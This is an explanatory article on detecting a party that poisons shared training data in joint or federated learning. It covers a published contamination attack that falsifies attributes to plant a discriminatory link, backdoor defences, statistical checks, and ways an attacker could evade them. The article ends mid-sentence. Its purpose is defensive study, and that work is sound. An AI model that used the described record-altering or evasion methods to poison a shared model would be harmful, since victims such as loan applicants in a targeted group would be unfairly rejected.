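# Detecting a Party That Contributes Poisoned Data to Joint Model Training

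## Joint training and the contaminating party

In joint training, several organisations train one machine-learning model on data from all of them without showing each other their records. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, give the example of four hospitals that train a diagnostic model together because their combined records cover a wider range of patients than any one hospital's. Banks have a similar reason to train jointly, since each bank's records may show only a small part of a fraud scheme that runs through several banks. Five banks in Singapore have begun to pool transaction data to identify scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). Swift (2025), the cooperative that runs a messaging network for banks, reported a trial with 13 institutions in which a joint model was twice as effective at identifying known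 frauds as a model trained on one institution's data, though the ten million transactions were artificial.

The gain depends on honest contributions, but participants cannot inspect each other's records. Hayes and Ohrimenko (2018), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, described how a participant can exploit this by altering some of its own records so that the joint model learns a false link between an attribute and a label. An attribute is any recorded property of a case, such as age, sex or a word in a text, and the label is the answer the model has to predict. The participant that supplies the altered records is the contaminating party, and the attribute value and label it links are the contaminated attribute and the contaminated label. The coordinating party is the server or organisation that combines the contributions, trains the model and runs any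 checks.

The fewer the participants, the more influence each can have on the trained model. If thousands of people each contribute a few emails, no one person has much influence. Hayes and Ohrimenko considered groups of up to about twenty, where one member may supply a tenth of all the data. For federated learning between organisations (described below), *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives a typical range of 2 to 100 participants.

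### What the coordinating party can see

The simplest arrangement is to pool the records in one place. According to Allen and colleagues, medical data is usually pooled today in an ordinary cloud account with access controls, encryption and data-use agreements, so the participants have to trust the cloud provider. A trusted execution environment removes much of the need for that trust. It is a hardware-protected part of a processor that can decrypt and process data without the operator seeing it. *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) sets out the design that Hayes and Ohrimenko later assumed. In this design, the parties first agree on the training code. Each party then obtains proof from the processor that the processor is running only that code (remote attestation), and sends its records encrypted. The processor releases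 only the trained model.

The operator of such a machine sees nothing useful, but the agreed code reads every record unencrypted and can track who sent it. The parties can therefore write any check they like into the code beforehand. This is the best arrangement for detection, provided that the hardware's protection holds. *Private Computation Space* (2026), which describes a system for agricultural research, lists three recent software-only attacks that break the protection of one widely used AMD technology.

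Secure multi-party computation replaces the protected hardware with cryptography. *UTrace* (2024) defines it as a way for several parties to compute a function of their inputs while learning nothing beyond what the output reveals. In the versions common in machine learning, each data owner splits its records into shares that are meaningless on their own and sends them to two, three or four servers, which train the model on the shares. Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022), in *SafeNet*, point out that the servers cannot easily spot poisoned samples because they never hold readable records, and that the usual definition of security for these protocols does not cover data owners with poisoned data. The protocol guarantees a correct computation even if the inputs are poisoned. The servers can still check the data, but they have to do so by computing on the shares, and the coordinating party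 learns only the result of the check.

In federated learning, the records never leave their owners. The coordinating party sends out the current model, each participant trains it on its own data and returns an update (the change in the model's parameters), and the coordinating party averages the updates into the next version. *DisAgg* (2026) notes that in the plain form of the method these updates arrive in clear text, so the coordinating party can see each participant's update, though not the underlying records. Because updates can themselves leak private information, many systems add secure aggregation, in which each participant masks its update and the masks cancel out in the sum, so the server learns only the sum. According to *CQSA* (2026), this also limits the server's ability to detect misbehaviour. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and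 Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes a plan for Swift's fraud model that put the federated server inside a trusted execution environment and added secure aggregation so that the server would not learn which bank had contributed what. This protects the banks' privacy but makes it harder to identify which of them sent altered data.

Poisoning can be a serious threat even among organisations that know each other by name. When Chaudhari and colleagues let the adversary control one data owner out of 20, a backdoor attack succeeded every time, and the standard accuracy measures did not reveal it. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) argued that poisoning may matter less in this setting because an adversary is less likely to compromise an organisation than a phone, and cited experiments in which poisoning had only a minor impact. *Private Computation Space* leaves data poisoning out of its threat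 model on similar grounds, since its collaborators form a closed pool. This reasoning applies to an outsider who must first break in. A bank can alter its own records without breaking in, and it may have a commercial motive to do so.

### The release rule

In Hayes and Ohrimenko's setting, the parties pool their data. Each party has a private training set and a private validation set, which contains records kept out of training to measure a model's errors. The parties review the training code, then send both sets to a central server that they trust to run the code faithfully and leak nothing. The server trains a joint model on the union of all the training sets (the joint training set). It also trains a local model for each party on that party's training set alone. It then tests both models on the party's validation set and releases the joint model to the party only if it makes fewer errors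 than the local model. Otherwise, including in a tie, the party receives its local model.

The rule gives every participant a reason to supply useful data and discourages them from sending useless data just to spoil the result or spy on the others. It also restricts the contaminating party, whose attack fails unless the victims receive the joint model. That party must therefore leave the model good enough to win the comparison.

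That is a weak restriction because the rule is based on total error. Suppose one validation record in ten has the contaminated attribute, and the joint model wrongly gives the contaminated label to 22% of those records. These errors lower overall accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points. If training on ten times as much data raises accuracy by more than that, the victim gets the joint model and is on average better off with it.

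Hayes and Ohrimenko motivate the attack with a mortgage example. Several banks pool their client data to train a model that predicts whether to accept or reject an application. One bank creates a link in its data between a sensitive attribute, such as gender or race, and rejection. The joint model learns the link, so the other banks reject more applicants with that attribute, and some of those applicants go to the bank that created the link.

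To carry out this attack, the bank only needs to alter its own training and validation sets. Hayes and Ohrimenko do not assume that it has any particular knowledge of the other banks' data. The attack also doesn't use the model's parameters, so keeping the model encrypted on the server and only letting the parties query it does not prevent the attack. One attacker may also control several parties.

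### How the records change

Hayes and Ohrimenko describe the attack as a short procedure in which the order of the steps matters. Its inputs are the contaminating party's training set, the contaminated attribute values, the contaminated label and a budget, which is the number of records the party is willing to alter before it thinks detection is likely.

The procedure starts with records that already carry the contaminated label. In each one, it sets the attribute to the contaminated value and leaves the label alone. For example, the malicious bank takes applications it actually rejected and changes the applicant's sex to female. The procedure stops when the budget is used up. If the rejected applications run out first, it moves on to accepted ones and changes both the applicant's sex to female and the decision to a rejection. With text, the attacker inserts a chosen word into a document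 instead of overwriting an attribute.

A contaminating party with a small budget can therefore poison its data without falsifying any labels. The mix of labels is unchanged, and each altered record still looks like a rejected application in all but one respect.

An invented example shows how this is enough to create a link. Ten banks each contribute 2,000 applications to the joint training set. Women made 2,000 of the 20,000 applications, and the banks rejected 20% of applicants of either sex, so 400 of the women were rejected. One bank now records 300 of its rejected men as women. The set then has 2,300 women, of whom 700 are rejected, which raises the rejection rate among women from 20% to about 30%. The rate among men falls to under 19%. The bank has altered only 1.5% of all the records, without changing any decisions. The effect is large because few of the applicants were women; the same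 300 records would have moved the rate far less if half of the applicants had been women.

To measure whether the trained model has picked up the link, Hayes and Ohrimenko define contamination accuracy. Take a set of records $X$, the joint model $f_*$, the contaminated attribute values $a_1, \dots, a_{k'}$ and the contaminated label $l_r$. Then

$$\text{contamination accuracy} = \frac{|\{x \in X : f_*(x) = l_r \text{ and } x_1 = a_1, \dots, x_{k'} = a_{k'}\}|}{|\{x \in X : x_1 = a_1, \dots, x_{k'} = a_{k'}\}|}$$

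This metric is the share of records with the contaminated attribute to which the model assigns the contaminated label, regardless of their true label. It need not be zero without an attack, because some women's applications deserve rejection and a model trained on clean data will reject some of them. The rise in this share measures the attack's effect.

The attack resembles a backdoor, except that the contaminated attribute occurs naturally in the victims' records. In a backdoor attack, the adversary teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a few white pixels in the corner of an image, and must later give the model inputs that contain the trigger. Honest validation data contain no such inputs, so the model behaves normally on them. With a contaminated attribute, the contaminating party does not need to do anything after training, because ordinary applications from women set off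 the effect. Honest validation records also contain the attribute, so the coordinating party can find evidence of the attack in them if it knows where to look.

### Results of the attack

Contamination is measured by two rates, and published figures may use either one. The joint rate is the number of altered records as a share of the joint training set. The party rate is the same number as a share of the contaminating party's own data. In the experiments, the ADULT dataset has 20,000 training records split among ten parties with 2,000 each. If one party alters 1,000 of its records, the joint rate is 5% and the party rate is 50%.

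What the model learns depends on the joint rate. Once the server has pooled the data, who supplied the altered records makes no difference to training, so Hayes and Ohrimenko did not vary the number of malicious parties in this experiment. The party rate matters for a check that compares the parties with each other. An attacker that controls five of the ten parties can reach the same joint rate of 5% with a party rate of only 10% in each.

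Hayes and Ohrimenko ran the attack on three public datasets. ADULT contains personal details from which the model had to predict a person's level of education, in four classes. CREDIT CARD contains payment histories and personal details from which the model had to predict default. For both datasets, each of ten parties held 2,000 records. NEWS20 consists of newsgroup postings on 20 topics, and its 10,747 training texts gave each of ten parties about 1,075. Hayes and Ohrimenko used a neural network with two hidden layers for ADULT and CREDIT CARD, and a convolutional network for the NEWS20 texts. They repeated each experiment 50 times with fresh random partitions of the data and averaged the results.

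| Dataset | Contaminated attribute | Contaminated label | Contamination accuracy without altered records | At a joint rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT | Race recorded as "Black" | Low education | 0% | 22% |
| CREDIT CARD | Single and male | Default | 11% | 23% |
| NEWS20 | The word "Computer" | Baseball | 0% | 37% |
| NEWS20 | The word "BMW" | Baseball | 0% | 38% |

On ADULT, the clean model assigned none of the Black people in the validation set to the lowest class, while the contaminated model assigned more than a fifth of them to it. On CREDIT CARD, the corresponding figure doubled. Hayes and Ohrimenko also repeated the ADULT attack with "high" education as the contaminated label, and concluded that the attack's success did not depend on the choice of label.

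At a joint contamination rate of 5%, half of the contaminating party's records are false. On ADULT, if fewer than half of the people in that party's data belonged to the lowest class, the procedure must have relabeled everyone in that class and then begun to relabel people from other classes.

Even so, the joint model had higher validation accuracy than the local models on every dataset and at every level of contamination tested. The margin shrank as the number of altered records increased but never disappeared, so every party would have received the contaminated model under the release rule, and overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The coordinating party could not have noticed the shrinking margin either, because it has only the joint model and does not know how accurate a clean one would have been. However, the datasets were too small to give each party a private validation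 set, so these accuracies come from a single shared one. A bank with few or unusual validation records might have seen a different result.

Hayes and Ohrimenko tried using three simple checks that go beyond overall accuracy, each for a different trace of the altered records. They judged these checks insufficient as a general defence and instead proposed adversarial training, which discourages the joint model from producing outputs that reveal which party a record came from.

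One trace of contamination appears in the joint model's errors. The model assigns the contaminated label to honest records that have the contaminated attribute but a different true label, so these errors all share the same predicted label.

The attack also changes the contaminating party's data before any training takes place. In the invented mortgage example, women initially make up 10% of the applicants at each bank, and the malicious bank's alterations raise its share to 25%. If the procedure reaches relabelling, that bank's rejection rate also rises.

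The remaining trace appears when the coordinating party trains a model on everyone else's data and tests it on the records of the party left out. When the malicious bank is left out, the training data does not contain the false link. The model will then tend to predict acceptance for an application that the bank accepted and relabelled as a rejection, which counts as an error against the bank's label.

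## Precision on each label of the validation set

The easiest trace to look for is the one in the joint model's errors, since the coordinating party already has the trained model and validation records to test it on. It needs a measure that treats each label separately. Precision on a label is the share of the records assigned to it by the model that truly carry it. Recall is the share of the records truly carrying the label that the model finds. If the model assigns $N$ records to a label, $T$ of them correctly, and $R$ records truly carry the label, then

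$$\text{precision} = \frac{T}{N}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{T}{R}$$

Suppose ten banks train a model to sort mortgage applications into four risk grades and test it on 10,000 validation applications. The model puts 2,500 of them in the worst grade, and 1,750 of those belong there, so precision on that grade is 0.70. If 3,250 of the 10,000 belong in the worst grade, recall is 0.54.

In this check, the coordinating party trains the joint model on all the parties' records, runs it on the validation records, computes precision for each label, and flags any label with unusually low precision.

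If one bank has linked women to the worst grade, the joint model gives that grade to some women who would otherwise have received a better one. Most of them do not belong there, so precision on the worst grade falls. Recall on that grade does not fall and may rise slightly, because a few of the women moved do belong there. The loss of correctly graded women is spread across the other three grades. Overall accuracy hardly changes, because most applications come from men.

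### How far precision falls

Suppose the attack adds $m$ assignments to the contaminated label, of which a share $s$ happens to be correct. Precision becomes

$$\frac{T + s\,m}{N + m}$$

Writing $p = T/N$ for precision before the attack, the fall is

$$p - \frac{T + s\,m}{N + m} = \frac{m}{N+m}\,(p - s)$$

The drop in precision therefore depends on how many assignments the attack adds relative to the existing ones, and on how much less accurate the added ones are.

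In the example, women make up 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants, and the attack raises the share of them placed in the worst grade by 22 percentage points, so $m = 220$. Hayes and Ohrimenko measured a rise of the same size in contamination accuracy on ADULT at a joint rate of 5%. With $s = 0.2$, the worst grade now holds 2,720 applications, 1,794 of them correctly placed, and precision falls from 0.70 to about 0.66. Overall accuracy falls by at most 1.3 percentage points, since 44 of the moved applications are now correctly graded and at most 176 were before.

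Precision also varies by chance with the choice of validation records. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is roughly $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, or 0.009 here. A fall of 0.04 is more than four standard errors. But if the attack raises the share of women in the worst grade by only 3 points, then $m = 30$ and precision falls to 0.694. That drop is less than one standard error, which is too small to distinguish from chance. In this example, $m$ has to reach about 95 before precision falls by two standard errors.

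An attack on a small group can therefore do a lot of harm to its members without visibly lowering precision. If only 100 of the 10,000 applicants had the contaminated attribute, the model could wrongly downgrade 30 of them and precision would still fall by less than a standard error. The fall is also small if many people in the group truly have the contaminated label, because $s$ is then closer to $p$.

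The check works better when the model rarely makes mistakes on clean data. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten participants trained a model to recognise hand-drawn sketches. Three of them relabelled their circles as donuts, which affected 64% of all the circles in the training data. The trained model classified 12.6% of the 500 test circles as donuts, compared with 0.6% without the attack, an increase of 60 circles. Overall accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 96.5%. If precision on donuts had been about 0.976 before the attack, in line with overall accuracy, the 60 extra errors would have reduced it to about 0.87, and a fall of ten points is easy to see on a label that the model almost always gets right.

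### The missing baseline

These drops are all measured against the precision of a clean model, which the coordinating party does not have. It has only one joint model, trained on data that may be contaminated. Some labels are also harder to predict than others, so comparing precision across labels may not reveal a drop. For example, if precision is 0.66 on the worst risk grade and 0.78, 0.71 and 0.63 on the other three, the worst grade does not have the lowest precision.

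As a partial substitute, the coordinating party could use a model trained before the suspected party joined as a baseline, if the kind of applicant has not changed since. The local models that the server trains under the release rule could also help, since those of the honest parties are uncontaminated. However, each was trained on a tenth of the data and makes more errors of every kind, so the coordinating party could only compare how precision varies across labels, not how high it is.

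Hayes and Ohrimenko tested the check against their own attack on ADULT. With 10% of the joint training data altered, precision was visibly lower on the contaminated label than on the other labels. This is the largest attack possible for one attacker among ten equal parties, because the attacker alters all 2,000 of its records. They reported that the difference shrank when fewer records were altered but gave no figures for lower rates, so the result doesn't show at what rate the check stops working.

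On NEWS20 they found the check unreliable because precision varied too much from label to label. The size of the validation set partly explains this. Its 7,125 texts cover 20 topics, or about 356 per topic. If true precision were 0.70 on every topic, the standard error for each would be about 0.024, and the lowest of the 20 would typically be 4.5 points below the average by chance. The larger attack in the mortgage example lowered precision by less than that. Some topics are also harder to tell apart than others, which adds to the variation.

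### Finding the attribute and the party

If precision is low on a label, the coordinating party knows to investigate that label. It cannot identify the contaminated attribute from this value alone, as Hayes and Ohrimenko noted, or the party that supplied the altered records, because the joint model was trained on all the parties' data together.

The coordinating party can find the attribute by computing precision separately for each group of records that share an attribute value. In the mortgage example, the clean model puts 250 women in the worst grade, 175 of them correctly. All the added assignments fall within this small group, so they make up a much larger share of its total than of the total for all applicants in that grade.

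| Added assignments | Precision on the worst grade, all applicants | Fall in standard errors | Precision on the worst grade, women only | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | – |
| 30 | 0.694 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 1.8 |
| 220 | 0.66 | 4.4 | 0.47 | 8.1 |

Grouping also helps with the missing baseline. The attack hardly affects men, so the coordinating party can compare the model's precision for women with its precision for men. A gap may have a cause other than poisoning, such as less training data on women, but it narrows the search to one attribute and one label.

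Checking each label within each attribute value requires many more comparisons. A table with 100 attribute values and four labels gives 400 combinations, and about nine of them would be two or more standard errors too low by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm near 5%, the coordinating party would have to set its threshold at about 3.7 standard errors. Only the larger attack would still stand out clearly. The attacker can also contaminate a combination of attributes, as Hayes and Ohrimenko did with "single" and "male" on CREDIT CARD, and 100 attribute values form almost 5,000 pairs. With text, every word is a possible attribute. Hayes and Ohrimenko raised a similar difficulty with methods that make a model fair with respect to chosen attributes. They noted that the parties could ask for fairness on every attribute if there are few, but hardly on every word.

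Computing precision on each party's own validation set is less useful for finding the culprit. All the parties use the same joint model, so the false link lowers precision for every honest party whose records contain the attribute. The results are also noisier because each set is smaller. A bank with 1,000 validation applications would have about 250 in the worst grade before the attack and 22 more after it. Precision would fall by the same 0.04, but that is only 1.4 standard errors in a sample this small. Measuring precision this way mainly helps the parties themselves, since a bank with many female applicants may see a larger fall than the pooled one.

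### When the attacker also supplies validation data

Under the release rule, a party that falsifies its validation records affects only which model it receives. Falsified records become a problem if the coordinating party pools the validation sets to run the check.

In the mortgage example, the attack with 220 added assignments leaves the pooled precision at 0.66. To bring it back to 0.70, the contaminating party needs about 367 more validation records for which both the label and the joint model's prediction are the worst grade. The party controls 1,000 of the 10,000 records, so it can include them. If it also records all these applicants as women, the same records restore precision among women to 0.70, which defeats the check by attribute group too.

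The coordinating party can avoid this by testing the model on records from a source that none of the participants controls. If it has no such source, it can compute precision on each party's validation set and take the median, so that one falsified set has little effect. Falsified validation records may expose the party that sent them, because the false link holds in that party's data and the joint model does unusually well on that data. An attacker that does not falsify its validation set avoids that risk, because its results look like everyone else's.

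### Letting the participants vote

In federated learning the validation records stay with the participants, but training produces many versions of the model, and the earlier ones can serve as baselines. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses earlier versions to evaluate each new one, and aims to detect a backdoor inserted during a round of training.

In each round, the server sends ten randomly chosen participants the new model and the most recent versions it has accepted. Each participant runs these models on its own data. For every class, it measures the share of its records that belong to the class but receive another label, and the share that belong to another class but receive this label. The second share is based on the same errors that lower precision, but its denominator is all the records instead of only those assigned the label. The participant then calculates how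 much each share changed from one version to the next, which with ten classes gives 20 numbers for each pair of consecutive versions.

The participant checks whether the newest step is abnormal by computing its local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. If this exceeds the average for recent accepted steps, the participant votes to reject the new model. If a quorum of participants votes to reject it, the server discards the new model and goes back to the previous version.

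Andreina and colleagues tested the method on two image collections. They divided CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, among 100 participants, and FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters, among 3,550. The data were unevenly distributed, and none of the voting participants held examples of the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 the attacker taught the model to classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. On FEMNIST it relabelled a whole class. In both cases a single attacker also scaled up its update to replace the global model, a more abrupt intervention than altering some records.

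With a history of 20 steps and a quorum of five votes, the participants caught every attack. They rejected 2% to 4% of the honest rounds on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. The participants' varied data helped, since the server rejected 11% to 19% of the honest CIFAR-10 rounds when it voted alone using its own small dataset.

Detection depended heavily on the length of the history. With 10 steps instead of 20, the participants missed every attack on FEMNIST, and with 30 they missed 60% of the attacks in one CIFAR-10 configuration. Andreina and colleagues also tried an attacker that knew the method and adjusted its update until the update passed the test on the attacker's own data. The participants still detected most of these attempts, because the attacker could not see the data they would use to vote.

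Participants can lie about their votes. Andreina and colleagues estimated that a group of ten voters could tolerate up to three dishonest ones, after allowing for honest voters whose data did not reveal the attack. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (*PoCQ*, 2026) criticised two other voting schemes because nobody can verify a vote based on private validation data. A dishonest voter in those schemes risks only its reputation. Their own method evaluates the updates directly, without private validation data, and publishes the values behind each vote so that others can recompute it.

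The voters in BaFFLe examine only the combined model, so the method works with secure aggregation, but the server cannot tell which party spoiled a round that it rejects. If the same bank uses the same altered records in every round, the server may keep rejecting rounds without learning whom to exclude.

In a small consortium, the method may also miss a bank that altered its records before training began. It detects sudden changes between versions of the model, and the altered records may not cause one. The false link can grow gradually as the model learns, and each accepted version then makes the next one look normal. Andreina and colleagues inserted two backdoors before turning on the defence and found that these faded quickly. But those were isolated insertions into an immature model, whereas altered records remain in the training data throughout.

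Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, had participants test smaller combinations of updates. In their main configuration, the server averaged the updates of 50 participants into ten sub-models and sent each one to three participants, who reported for each class whether the sub-model classified it correctly. The server gave a sub-model less weight if a tester flagged it and discarded it if more than half of its testers did. This narrows suspicion to the five participants whose updates formed the sub-model. The server must be able to average chosen subsets of updates, so the method doesn't work if the server learns only the overall sum.

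### Later tests

Later tests only partly confirmed BaFFLe's reported detection rates. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) compared BaFFLe with a newer method on three image and two text datasets, with ten participants. BaFFLe's performance was unstable and generally better on text. When four of the ten participants attacked in successive rounds, the backdoor still succeeded more than 45% of the time on average. In another text test with 20 participants, the backdoor's success rate stayed below 10% even when 40% of participants were malicious, whereas it reached 99.7% without a defence.

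The image attacks used a small square of pixels as the trigger, so the attacker could preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary images and leave the voters little to detect. The text attack disturbed ordinary predictions more. *Federated Art Chase* shows the same problem as the image attacks. When 6.8% of the training sketches contained a white pattern in the corner as a trigger, the model followed it about 22% of the time, but accuracy on clean sketches fell by only 0.3 points. This problem does not arise with a contaminated attribute.

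*CrowdGuard* (2022) had already reported that a backdoor on CIFAR-10 worked on 80% of the relevant images despite BaFFLe, and on all of them despite the method of Zhao and colleagues. In the test of Zhao and colleagues' method, 45% of the 20 participants were malicious. The attacker in these tests adjusted its training to make its update inconspicuous. A party that only sends records to a central server cannot do that, so the failures are stronger evidence about federated learning than about pooled data. Both comparisons also come from papers that propose a competing defence, and neither repeats Hayes and Ohrimenko's test of precision on pooled records.

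Some newer designs give validation a smaller role. In *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for models that classify road conditions, the server first examines how each participant's update changes the model's parameters, then validates the combined model.

Testing each participant's own model can reveal more about who contributed poisoned data than testing the joint model. *BRFID* (2026) reports such a test for a model that detects network intrusions. When one participant flipped labels in its training data, the joint model's accuracy remained stable. On a shared test set, however, the accuracy of that participant's own model fell from 99.96% to 97.65% when the participant flipped 40% of its labels, and to 84.33% at 60%. The honest participants' models had no similar drop.

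The coordinating party could do something similar with pooled data, since the server already trains a local model for each party under the release rule. It could run each local model on the other parties' validation records and compare precision on each label. The contaminating party's local model learns from altered records at the party rate instead of the much lower joint rate, so the false link should be much stronger in that model. The comparison would also flag an honest bank whose clients differ from everyone else's. The modest fall in *BRFID* at 40% suggests that overall accuracy would be too coarse a measure for this comparison.

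## Chi-square tests of attributes between parties

The coordinating party can also compare the parties' records directly before it trains any model. The malicious bank in the mortgage example has recorded some of its rejected men as women, so women make up a larger share of its applicants than of the other banks'. A chi-square test shows whether such a difference is larger than chance would normally produce. Hayes and Ohrimenko suggested running it as an independence test on every pair of parties, to check whether an attribute's distribution depends on which party supplied the record.

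### From a table of counts to a p-value

Each of the ten banks again holds 2,000 applications, 10% of them from women. Suppose one bank carries out the attack on 20 of its rejected applications, a party rate of 1%. About two of the 20 already came from women, so the bank's count of women rises by 18, from 200 to 218. The table below compares this bank with an honest one. These numbers and all later calculations on the mortgage example are based on invented data, not an experiment.

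| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious bank | 218 (209) | 1,782 (1,791) | 2,000 |
| Honest bank | 200 (209) | 1,800 (1,791) | 2,000 |
| Total | 418 | 3,582 | 4,000 |

The figures in brackets are the counts expected if women made up the same share of applicants at both banks. Each expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total. For women at either bank, that is 2,000 × 418 / 4,000 = 209.

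The test statistic adds up the squared gaps between the observed counts $O$ and the expected counts $E$, each divided by the expected count:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E} = \frac{81}{209} + \frac{81}{209} + \frac{81}{1791} + \frac{81}{1791} \approx 0.87$$

A table with more cells gives a larger sum by chance alone, so interpreting the sum requires the table's degrees of freedom, the number of cells that can vary freely once the totals are fixed. A table with $r$ rows and $c$ columns has $(r-1)(c-1)$ degrees of freedom. The table here has one, because the number of women at one bank determines the other three cells.

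The p-value is the probability that two banks with the same underlying share of women would produce a statistic at least as large as the one observed. For a statistic of 0.87 with one degree of freedom, the p-value is about 0.35, so roughly one honest pair in three would differ by this much or more. Analysts usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant, which requires a statistic above 3.84 with one degree of freedom or 9.49 with four.

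If the bank alters 100 records instead of 20, its count of women rises to 290. The expected count becomes 245, the statistic rises to 18.8 and the p-value falls to about 0.00001.

The null hypothesis is that the parties do not differ. An online statistics text from the City University of New York calls this version a test of homogeneity and states its null hypothesis as the attribute having the same distribution in every population. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis and is therefore the warning sign. The p-value is not the probability that the bank is honest, which also depends on how common cheating is and how much honest banks differ.

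### The published p-values

Hayes and Ohrimenko ran the test on every pair of ADULT parties and compared the pairs that included the contaminating party with those that didn't. When that party had altered 1% of its data, the p-values for both kinds of pair were between 0.30 and 0.40. When it had altered more than 5%, the p-values for its pairs were far below 0.05.

The paper interprets these results the wrong way round, treating p-values of 0.30 to 0.40 as grounds for rejecting the null hypothesis and p-values far below 0.05 as grounds for accepting it. The numbers make sense once "rejecting" and "accepting" are swapped. At 1% there were no grounds to reject the hypothesis that the parties were alike, and above 5% the test clearly rejected it. The mortgage arithmetic gives p-values of the same order, 0.35 at 1% and 0.00001 at 5%.

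The range reported for honest pairs, 0.30 to 0.40, is also odd. When two parties draw their records from the same population, every p-value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, so only a tenth of honest pairs should fall in that range. The reported range is probably an average of some kind, but even an average should be a little higher, at about 0.5. Chance could explain the difference if the average came from a single division of the data, since the 36 honest pairs involve only nine parties.

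In the mortgage example, p-values would average 0.50 for honest pairs and 0.38 for pairs that include a bank with a party rate of 1%. Alterations at that rate lower the average p-value, but a single test would usually miss them. With a threshold of 0.05, it would flag 15% of the pairs with the malicious bank and 5% of the honest ones.

Both published percentages are party rates, so they describe much smaller attacks than the main attack on ADULT, in which one party altered half of its records. In the mortgage example, an attack on that scale would raise the bank's count of women from 200 to 1,100 and the statistic to more than 900. When data is divided at random, as in these experiments, the test would catch such an attack immediately.

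### The smallest party rate the test can find

A general estimate needs the difference that the attack creates and the difference that arises by chance. Let $p$ be the share of records that have the attribute before the attack, $n$ the number of records per party and $r$ the party rate. A share $p$ of the altered records already had the attribute, so the attack raises the party's share by $r(1-p)$. The difference in shares between two honest parties has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$.

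To give a p-value below 0.05, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. The true difference has to be larger than that, or chance would push the observed one below the threshold half of the time. Adding 0.84 standard errors raises the probability of detection to 80%. Setting $r(1-p)$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $r$ gives

$$r \approx 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{2p}{(1-p)\,n}}$$

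With $p = 0.1$ and $n = 2{,}000$, this is 3.0%. It rises to 3.1%, or 63 records, after allowing for the slightly greater chance variation that comes with a larger share of women. The attack must be stronger when the attribute has more values. If the same 10% group were one of five values instead of two, the table would have four degrees of freedom and the party rate would have to reach almost 4%.

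The formula also contains the share $p$, so the test works best on rare attributes. With 2,000 records per party, the lowest party rate the test would find is about 1.1% if 1% of applicants had the attribute, and about 9% if half did. This favours the coordinating party, because an attacker needs fewer records to create a false link when the attribute is rare.

These figures are for a coordinating party that runs one test on one pair and already suspects the right attribute. Ten parties form 45 pairs, and testing each pair on 13 attributes takes 585 tests. If every party were honest, about 29 would still give a p-value below 0.05. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, warns against repeating a pairwise comparison over all pairs for this reason.

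One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the risk of any false alarm at or below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With 585 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.000085 to raise an alarm, and the 2.8 in the formula becomes about 4.8. The smallest party rate that the test detects 80% of the time rises to about 5.5%. At a party rate of 5%, the corrected test would miss about a third of attacks on any given pair, while a single uncorrected test would almost never miss one.

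| Records per party | Party rate found 80% of the time, one test | Altered records | Party rate found 80% of the time, 585 tests | Altered records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.1% | 63 | 5.5% | 111 |
| 20,000 | 0.95% | 190 | 1.6% | 330 |
| 200,000 | 0.30% | 590 | 0.51% | 1,020 |

When the number of records grows a hundredfold, the detectable party rate falls by a factor of about ten, because it is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The attacker can then alter about ten times as many records unnoticed. Larger datasets help the coordinating party if the strength of the false link depends on the joint rate, but they would help the attacker if an attack needed only a fixed number of altered records, however large the joint training set.

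### Comparing all the parties at once

The coordinating party can cut the number of tests by putting all the parties in one table. NIST describes the same procedure for five production lots of diodes. Samples of 300 from each lot contained 36, 46, 42, 63 and 38 defective diodes. The statistic was 12.1 with four degrees of freedom, above the threshold of 9.49, so the lots did not all have the same defect rate.

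That result did not identify the lot responsible. NIST then compared all ten pairs of lots using the Marascuilo procedure, which allows for the number of comparisons, and no pair differed significantly. The comparisons involving the fourth lot came closest to significance. A coordinating party could likewise have good evidence that some party's data is unusual but too little to tell which party's.

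Testing each party against all the others combined works better for finding a single culprit. The nine other banks together give a more precise estimate of the usual share of women than any one of them does. This approach also needs only ten comparisons per attribute, or 130 in all. In the mortgage example, the share of a party's records that must be poisoned for the test to detect it 80% of the time, after correcting for multiple comparisons, falls from 5.5% to about 3.6%, or 71 records.

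An attacker that controls several parties can spread the altered records among them, which weakens every version of the test. If five of the ten parties each had a party rate of 10%, the pairwise tests would still find the attack, since 25 of the 45 pairs include one honest and one contaminated party. But the tests would only show two differing groups of five parties, and the p-values would not indicate which group is honest.

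### Honest differences

Hayes and Ohrimenko divided ADULT among the parties at random. This is the most favourable condition for the test, because any difference between honest parties then comes from chance, which the p-value accounts for. Their main objection to the check was that real parties' data will often be less similar than this. They called the other two checks unreliable, but described this one as highly dependent on the type and structure of the data.

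In another experiment, to test their own defence, the researchers gave each of nine parties the ADULT records of different occupations. They did not report independence tests for this split. Parties formed this way could easily differ in sex and age without anyone altering a record, and the chi-square test would flag those differences just as it flags contamination.

More data makes this problem worse. Suppose women make up 10% of the applicants at one honest bank and 10.5% at another. With 2,000 applications each, the p-value is about 0.6. With 200,000 each, it is about 0.0000002. The difference between the banks is the same, but the larger samples allow the test to detect it. Between large organisations, almost every attribute would give a significant result.

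An effect size measures how large a difference is, separately from the evidence that it exists. A common one for tables of counts is Cramér's V:

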